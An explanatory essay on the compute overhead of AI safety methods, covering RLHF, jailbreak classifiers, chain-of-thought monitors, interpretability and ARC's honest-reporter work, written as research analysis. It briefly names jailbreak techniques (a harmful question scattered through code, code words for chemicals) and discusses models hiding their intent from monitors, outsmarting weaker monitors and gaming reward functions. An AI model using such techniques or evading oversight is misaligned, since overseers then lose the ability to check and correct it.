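Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then compared answers that models had produced, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. OpenAI then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model rated highly.

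*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the compute used for its largest model in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the later imitation stage took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. These two later stages added about 1.8% to GPT-3's training compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a lower outside estimate, about 0.1% for imitation and 0.2% for learning from the comparisons. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The reinforcement learning used 256,000 episodes, each an attempt to answer one prompt. With 2,048 tokens per episode and 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, training a model with 175 billion parameters takes 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.17% of GPT-3's training compute. The version that OpenAI measured also kept training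 on ordinary text so that the model would not lose existing skills. This probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, OpenAI used most of the extra compute to preserve those skills.

Leike estimates that aligning InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. This is higher than a compute-only figure because it also counts people's work. Training the 6-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 examples used less than 0.001% of GPT-3's training compute.

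In return, OpenAI got a much more useful product. An InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* equates this gain with using more than 130 times the training compute. The alignment tax was strongly negative on those benchmarks, although other language benchmarks showed little or no improvement.

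The low cost also depended on generalisation. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages and about computer code, where OpenAI had not supervised it. If people had needed to rate answers separately in every language and subject, each one would have added to the cost. But generalisation can't correct the raters' mistakes.

### Classifiers that guard a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers write rules about what the model may and may not discuss, and a language model uses the rules to generate examples of harmless and harmful conversations. Two smaller models train on the examples. One checks each request,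 and the other scores the answer after every token and can cut it off.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that running a model with classifiers to block jailbreaks took 23.7% more compute than running it without them. The guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked.

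People had also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than the version with 23.7% overhead, so this result is weak evidence of how well that version resists attack. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak of the first generation in a bug bounty programme.

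*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. These attacks often make the model less capable too. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and 32% under another.

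The remedy was a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, but it used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers. The later designs use less compute. The table shows each system's compute relative to the original pair and the number of serious successes that human attackers had against it. Cunningham and colleagues count a success as serious if the attack gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

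| System | Compute relative to the original pair | Serious successes | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

In the third system, a small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. If the larger classifier needs 1 unit per conversation, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Reducing the average much further therefore required a first stage that uses less compute.

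The fourth system uses a linear probe for this. As the guarded model writes, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation seems. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them uses about 377,000 FLOP per token, while even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as much. The probe passes 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

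The 3.5% in the table is a share of the earlier classifiers' compute. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses to serve its traffic. If the probe uses almost no compute and 5.5% of that traffic reaches the classifier, the classifier must use about 18% as much compute as Opus 4 does on the same text. The same classifier would add about 5% to the compute needed to run a model that uses a fifth as much as Opus 4.

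This is a large improvement in about a year, and it doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. Attackers had eight serious successes in 993,000 queries against the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the original pair's rate. The numbers are too small to rank the newer systems, and skilled attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic ran the fourth system in the background on a month of real traffic, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

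A safety method's first measured overhead can thus be a poor guide to its eventual overhead. Rejecting classifiers in 2025 because of their 24% overhead would have been a mistake, but assuming that every method with high overhead will improve in the same way would be just as risky. This reduction was possible because most conversations are plainly harmless and the guarded model had already computed most of what the probe needed.

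### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model, called a monitor, can read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well monitors could predict properties of a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

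OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute to see how model size affects how easy a model is to monitor. It found that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more compute to answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

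Suppose the smaller model has a fifth of the larger model's parameters and needs eight times as many tokens to do equally well. Each answer then takes 8/5, or 1.6, times the compute, so the monitorability tax is 60% more compute to run the model. OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. If the developer is willing to use 1.6 times the compute anyway, the larger model could reason for longer and might do slightly better than the smaller one, and the tax is then that difference in performance.

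The tax varies with the models and the amount of reasoning, and OpenAI gives no single percentage for it. It counts only the compute used to run the models, so it leaves out the fact that the smaller model also takes less compute to train. OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, so a chance difference between training runs could affect the comparison.

The monitor needs compute as well. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, and the extra compute helped more when they could read the chain of thought. A developer can also ask the monitored model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read its reasoning about the question. This adds compute only when the developer wants a closer look.

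In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said its new large-scale monitoring system uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce text or actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack, and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all use of Astra, as well as all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

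In this system, monitors read the chain of thought while classifiers check the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff can't clear it in that time. Because the system doesn't block actions in advance, an agent may do harm before anyone responds.

The 20% is a share of inference compute, but some of that inference happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model first produces attempts and then learns from them. Producing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, by the usual rules of thumb. Inference is therefore a quarter of the total, and monitoring adds 5% to the compute for that stage of training. The increase is larger if the model produces many attempts that it never trains on. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did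 not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute monitoring adds overall.

OpenAI's earlier *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a similar level of compute use for a different safeguard, a model that reasons about whether content breaks the company's policies. In areas such as biology, small classifiers first pick out relevant content for it to review. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of "total compute". If that means all the compute used to run the product, the safeguard added up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else (16/84).

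These overheads are far above the 1% for Anthropic's newer classifiers, but the methods do different jobs. The classifiers detect information about a few kinds of weapon. OpenAI's monitors have to detect when an agent is misusing its tools, which could happen in many ways that nobody has listed. The monitors also rely on the chain of thought accurately reflecting the model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't always do so, and the company's earlier research found that monitoring can lead a model to hide its intent.

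### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

The probes in Anthropic's classifiers detect only whether a conversation is harmful. Researchers who want a more general view of a model often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a type of programming error.

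In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models and said that they were only a small part of what the model had learned. It said that finding the full set with the same technique would take far more compute than training the model had, which would be an overhead of well over 100%.

Partial sets take much less compute. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Other researchers can reuse the autoencoders without retraining them, though a new model needs new ones.

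Using the features to monitor a deployed model would add compute for every token. Suppose each layer of a 9-billion-parameter model has 4,000 activations per token, and each layer's autoencoder has 16,000 features. Calculating one layer's features takes about 2 × 4,000 × 16,000 = 1.3 × 10^8 FLOP per token. The model itself uses about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so monitoring one layer adds 0.7% to the running compute, and monitoring 40 layers adds 28%.

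Even a full set of features would not be the explanation ARC is looking for, because it would leave out how the features interact. Anthropic's statement therefore gives some reason to doubt ARC's conjecture but does not refute it. It concerns one technique, which researchers apply after training and which aims for features that people can understand. ARC hopes to avoid both constraints.

### The argument that alignment will need high compute

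RLHF added less than 2% to training compute, partly because it was a short stage at the end. Some researchers think a short final stage will not be enough for models that have gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, presented this argument on behalf of his colleague Stephen McAleer and said where he disagreed with it. McAleer thinks alignment techniques have to improve with more compute, just as the agents do.

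Brown and McAleer agree that a little alignment training at the end is not enough. A model might learn to recognise the tasks used for this training and behave well only on those. McAleer would instead do the alignment work throughout reinforcement learning. He proposes training a grader to recognise cheating while another model tries to produce cheating that fools it. The grader then judges the agent during training and monitors it afterwards. To train the grader, the developer must know which attempts were cheating. Brown points out that the grader may be less reliable on tasks where nobody knows this.

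Brown gives no figures for the tax, but a simple example shows how large it could be. Suppose pretraining takes 80 units of compute, the agent's reinforcement learning takes 20, and training the grader takes as much as the agent's reinforcement learning. The grader then adds 20 units to 100, or 20%. If reinforcement learning grows to 80 units and the grader's training grows with it, the grader adds 80 units to 160, or 50%. The tax would keep rising towards 100% as reinforcement learning took up more of the training compute. A developer who accepts no more than 10% would need to train the grader with less compute.

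McAleer also argues that agents trained in this way pose a fundamentally different problem for alignment. Brown disagrees, accepting that greater capability makes alignment much harder but arguing that it amplifies familiar problems, such as models exploiting flaws in how they are scored. On his view, existing methods may be more useful, although they might still need more compute.

Their other disagreement more directly affects how much compute safety requires. McAleer thinks small, trusted models are unlikely to keep working as monitors, because more capable agents will eventually outsmart them. Brown agrees this is a valid concern but thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, since monitoring is the easier task. A monitor that reads each of the agent's tokens once adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the agent if it has a tenth of the agent's parameters, and about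 100% if it is the same size. If the agent grew tenfold and the small monitor still worked, the monitor's overhead would fall to about 1%.

Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier built from a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. This is some evidence for Brown's view, at least where people can say in advance what the monitor should look for. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally do better, which is closer to McAleer's worry. Neither company tested a monitor against an agent far more capable than any human, which is the case McAleer has in mind.

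### Compute spent on alignment research

Developers also use compute to look for better safety methods. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which it described in August 2026, are AI agents that work on alignment problems. Their compute goes to research, so it does not grow with each new model as the compute for RLHF or monitoring does. If a project used 10^24 FLOP and its results helped with ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, it would add 0.1% to their total compute.

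Any method the agents found would itself use compute, so the research is more valuable if it reduces the compute needed for a method that already works, as Anthropic's researchers did with the classifiers.

### Why low overheads may not carry over

The methods that need the least compute rely on people knowing what they are looking for. Anthropic could train a probe with little compute because its staff could write rules about weapons and then generate as many labelled examples as they needed. RLHF also relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. The compute used for either method doesn't include what it would take to find out whether an action is safe when no person can tell.

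When people can't judge a system's answers, a developer might have to get each label from a debate, a tree of questions or an explanation of the model. ARC's estimates for random networks do not yet provide such labels for trained models. Suppose a probe needs a million labelled examples, and the model it oversees uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. If each label takes as much compute as 1,000 answers, the labels take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each label takes as much as a million answers, as a full tree of questions six levels deep would, the labels take 20 times as much compute as the training run. Running the finished probe would add almost no compute in either case, so a developer can't tell from its low overhead how much compute the labels will take.

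## What is gained and lost by rejecting a proposal on cost

Anthropic could measure the overhead of its classifiers because it had built them, but nobody can measure the overhead of producing trustworthy labels for answers that no person can judge, because nobody yet knows how to produce them. Researchers still have to decide which ideas deserve years of work, and some drop an idea if they can't see how it could ever be competitive. Whether that is wise depends on how well people can estimate overhead in advance and on what happens to the ideas they drop.

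### Judging costs before anyone can measure them

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017) gives a reason for the requirement besides the race between developers. Christiano argues that it is easy to tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method falls short. For example, a method that forbids reinforcement learning might clearly put a developer at a disadvantage. Whether the disadvantage is 10% or a factor of a thousand depends on how useful reinforcement learning will be in systems that don't exist yet, and two sensible people could argue about that for years.

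Christiano thinks wishful thinking makes people in this position too optimistic about whether a method's future overhead will be acceptable. A researcher who requires the overhead to shrink towards zero as systems grow has a more definite question to answer, and has to give an argument instead of a guess. Christiano also wants methods that work with a wide range of AI techniques, because a method that works with every technique people can foresee is more likely to work with the ones they can't.

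Anthropic's classifiers showed that estimates of compute overhead are unreliable. But the classifiers' overhead fell sharply, so this case is no evidence that such estimates tend to be optimistic.

A strict bound on how a method's compute grows removes guesswork about the growth rate but barely limits the constant factor. ARC's conjecture and the bounds for doubly-efficient debate both allow constants so large that the compute required would be impractical.

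If a method already runs, a developer can measure its cost and decide whether to accept it, so none of this reasoning is needed. The argument that costs are hard to judge applies to methods for systems nobody has built, which are the ones ARC works on.

### Years spent on an unreachable goal

Christiano anticipated the objection that his standard was too demanding. He replied that it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible. He saw no fundamental obstruction, and until someone found one he gave a significant probability that the goal was feasible, or "almost possible", meaning that researchers would have to weaken it only slightly. If there was an obstruction, he wanted to understand it in detail. Researchers could then work on the part of the problem that remained, and governments and companies could prepare institutions for AI systems that nobody can fully align at an acceptable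 cost.

When the post appeared again on an alignment forum in 2019, its only commenter was not convinced. The commenter saw its strategy as aiming for a standard known to be sufficient for a good outcome, and settling for less only after finding a fundamental obstacle. The commenter objected that the standard may not be necessary for a good outcome, and that even if it is impossible to meet, people may never find that out. For example, researchers might try for several years to make an AI system provably robust, without ever succeeding or discovering why they failed. If the systems that developers actually train turn out to be robust enough that they never fail catastrophically, most of that work would have been useless.

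The example is about robustness, but it also applies to compute. Researchers could spend a decade looking for a way to explain a model with about as much compute as it took to train, without finding one or showing that none exists. Meanwhile, developers could be making their systems safe with a method that took three times as much compute and that the law required everyone to use.

Something like this had happened by 2026, nine years after Christiano's post. Nobody had met the standard for systems whose answers people can't judge, or shown that it couldn't be met. ARC had also weakened the goal, much as Christiano had allowed for, by accepting a constant overhead instead of one that shrinks towards zero.

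On the other hand, researchers have proved more about what is impossible than the commenter expected. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem that ARC illustrated with the diamond in the vault, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. An honest system would give its own best guess, while another might give whatever answer the evaluators would accept. If both perform equally well wherever the developers can check, feedback on their answers can't favour the honest one.

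Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on how the system behaves, even if all the feedback is correct. If anything, this is stronger than a result about cost, because a developer could use any amount of compute on more feedback of that kind and still have no guarantee. The theorem leaves open strategies that look inside the model, which is what ARC had been trying to do, and strategies that usually work but without a guarantee.

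Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of human judgements a sensitive argument needs. This impossibility result led them towards new assumptions about human judgement. Christiano had hoped for results like this, from which researchers can learn what to try next.

Both results hold within exact mathematical models, but neither shows whether any method for real systems needs little enough compute to be practical. The commenter doubted that theory or experiments could produce that sort of "crystallized knowledge" about something so complicated, and thought it would have to come from conceptual thinking. The commenter was pessimistic about conceptual thinking too, but less firmly, because it has occasionally been very important.

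A research group can limit the damage by deciding when to stop. Christiano partly does this when he forecasts that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within a year. It is much easier to show that an approach has fallen short by a certain date than to show that it can never work. The objection is also stronger against a whole field that follows one standard than against a single group. Anthropic's researchers built and improved their classifiers while ARC worked on explanations, and neither had to wait for the other.

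### The proposal ARC turned down

ARC applied its standard publicly in early 2022, when it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas for training an honest reporter. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sets out the rules (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). To win the smallest prize, an entrant had to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already described.

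One suggestion in the comments was to reward the predictor during training for using concepts that people understand. People would examine the network as neuroscientists examine a brain, and the predictor would score higher if they found parts corresponding to diamonds, robbers and sensors.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's report on the problem, replied that ARC's counterexample about gradient descent being more efficient than science already covered this. She granted that the idea might work in practice if the penalty was not too big and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of system, but wrote that "ARC isn't looking for a solution of that form."

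A questioner then asked why this objection would not defeat every remaining idea too. ARC already assumed that the dishonest reporter, which works out what a person would believe, might be simpler and faster than the honest one. The remaining ideas were all ways to push training away from the fast reporter and towards a slow one, so each carried some penalty. The questioner wanted to know why that was better than pushing the predictor from alien concepts towards familiar ones.

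Mark Xu, who also co-wrote the report, replied that one penalty applies to the reporter and the other to the predictor. Developers train the predictor in the same way as the unaligned benchmark, then add the reporter. He hoped that training the reporter would take perhaps 10% as much compute as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, while doubling the predictor's raises it to 210. For this problem, Xu said, being competitive mainly means leaving the predictor's training unchanged.

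Leaving the predictor alone also lets a developer who adds a reporter adopt any later improvement in how people train predictors. A developer who restricts the predictor's concepts may have to give up some of those improvements, and nobody can say in advance how much they will be worth. This is the earlier argument about losses that are hard to judge, and it is the best reason for treating the two cases differently.

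But the distinction holds only if the reporter needs much less compute than the predictor, which Xu described as something ARC was "assuming/hoping". If an honest reporter needed 50 times as much training compute as he supposed, it would take 500 units, compared with the predictor's 100, and the questioner's objection would apply in full. ARC itself worried that an honest translation might need more and more computation as the predictor grows, which would also weaken the distinction. So the compute objection doesn't rule out every proposal, but how far it applies depends on how much compute an honest reporter needs, which nobody has measured.

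Christiano separately criticized the human-concepts idea on the grounds that if developers rewarded the predictor for being interesting to examine, training would produce parts designed to look interesting. Someone would have to define what it means for those parts to be connected to the real computation, and ARC had no good candidate definition. This problem would remain even with unlimited compute, and an entrant who heard only the objection about compute might never have noticed it.

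Another commenter asked to see a strategy that ARC thought would work and that failed only because it needed too much compute. The commenter thought this would be useful because improving an inefficient solution is often easier than finding one. ARC replied that it had none. If a developer doesn't mind losing capability, the obvious approach is to train the model to predict what people would predict, and to use science and debate to improve people's predictions. But ARC knew of no method that would work for arbitrarily capable systems and was "merely very computationally expensive", and guessed that finding one would take researchers most of the way to a full solution.

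ARC wouldn't accept a solution that needs far more compute than ordinary training as the final result, but would have regarded one as major progress. Someone who rejected every such idea at the start might therefore discard the best available starting point.

### Rejecting too much and accepting too much

A researcher who rejects proposals because of their cost might reject a method that would later have become cheaper, or that developers would have used despite the expense. Classifiers are the clearest example of a method whose cost fell. The leading companies accepted delays in 2026, which suggests that developers will sometimes accept extra costs.

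The opposite mistake is to accept a method that needs little extra compute and works today but fails as systems become more capable. Christiano's example is an agent trained with a reward function that only roughly captures what people want. While the agent is weak, the difference hardly matters. Once the agent is sophisticated, it is likely to find ways of earning reward that nobody intended, unless the reward function has become more sophisticated too. Measuring compute can't reveal this problem, because the reward function uses no more compute when it fails than it did before.

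This is why Christiano pairs competitiveness with a second demand, that a method keep working equally well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. He expects this demand to rule out, for example, any approach in which people write reward functions by hand. He thinks people are also too easily optimistic about when a method will break down. Some will say that the problem can wait because researchers will have more computing power later. Christiano replies that they should be able to explain how more computing power would make the problem easy, and that a precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal that scales.

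Researchers could also choose a method that uses little compute and plan to repair it each time it starts to fail. The repairs take continuing work, which may slow a developer down as much as a method that uses more compute would have. This plan may be good if systems improve gradually and the failures are visible and mild. But if AI systems do most AI research, their successors may arrive faster than people can make the repairs.

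The two mistakes differ in how easily people can recover from them. If researchers wrongly reject a method, someone can return to it, though not quickly if it needs several years of engineering. If a developer relies on a low-compute method that fails unnoticed in a very capable system, there may be no second attempt. This is a reason to be more suspicious of low-compute methods than of compute-heavy ones, but a limit on compute encourages roughly the opposite. The first mistake also makes the second harder to recover from, because if researchers have dropped every compute-heavy method, a developer who finds out in time that the low-compute one is failing has nothing to replace it with.

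Separating the decision to study a method from the decision to use it can avoid some of this. A developer choosing a method for next year's model has to consider cost, but researchers have less reason to, as long as they can say what would have to change for the method to become affordable.

### Three invented proposals

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the best choice depends on circumstances. Suppose the first AI system past some level of capability has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without protection, and that only the first such system matters. The leading developer can choose among three methods. The first adds 5% to the cost of training and halves the risk, the second adds 100% and removes 95% of the risk, and the third multiplies the cost by 1,000 and removes 99.9% of the risk. If the chosen method takes so long that a rival builds such a system first, the rival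 uses no protection and the risk is 10%.

If compute grows fivefold each year, the methods delay the developer by about 11 days, five months and 4.3 years, respectively. The table shows the resulting chance of a catastrophe.

| Situation | 5% extra cost, partial protection | 100% extra cost, strong protection | 1,000 times the cost, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival three months behind | 5% | 10% | 10% |
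| A rival two years behind | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| A rule that binds every developer | 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

When a rival is close, the weakest method is the best choice because it is the only one the developer can finish in time. This would be true even if it removed only a tenth of the risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The developer would then be right to reject the other two methods because they need too much compute, but would still be in serious danger.

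The first row assumes that the rival keeps going whatever the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both. If the risk is low, they may race forever, but if it is high enough, endless racing is no longer sustainable. A developer whose rival also feared a catastrophe might therefore have time for the 100% method without any law. This is less likely when firms can hide their capabilities, because Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is then harder to sustain. It is also less likely when there are more firms, because in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others, described in the same paper, a more divided industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

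A two-year lead makes the 100% method the best by a wide margin and makes precise estimates of its compute less important. Such a lead covers up to 25 times the benchmark's compute, so it would be enough even if the method needed five times as much compute as expected. With a three-month lead, which covers only about 50% extra, an error of that size would decide the outcome. Christiano's worry about hard-to-judge overhead therefore matters most when the race is close.

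If a rule binds everyone, the most expensive method is the best choice. Drug companies already work under similar rules. They compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators won't let them sell a drug without extensive testing, and companies that cut corners risk rejection and enormous liability. Patients and doctors also prefer medicines proven safe, whereas customers of AI companies find it hard to judge how safe a product is.

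Drug regulators also control access to a national market, so a company can't escape their rules by making the drug elsewhere. But a dangerous AI system could do harm far from where it was trained, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt a costly rule alone.

The table therefore makes the thousandfold method look better than it is. Anyone who ignored the rule could use a thousandth of the compute to match a developer who followed it, and the rule would have to hold for more than four years. Suppose the 100% method's rule has a 99% chance of holding, and that a broken rule means the full 10% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.6%. The thousandfold method is better only if its own rule has more than about a 94% chance of holding. If that chance is 90%, the thousandfold method's risk is about 1%, and the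 100% method is best again.

The example also suggests which cost reductions would be most useful. Cutting the strong method's extra cost from 100% to just under 50% would let a developer with a three-month lead use it, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Reducing the thousandfold method to 50 times the cost would be a far larger technical achievement, but it wouldn't change either of the first two rows, since even a two-year lead allows for only 25 times the cost. Under a rule, it would shorten the delay from 4.3 years to 2.4. A group that expects a close race should therefore work on methods whose cost is just beyond what a developer's lead allows, while a group that expects governments to intervene has good reason to keep working on the very expensive ones.
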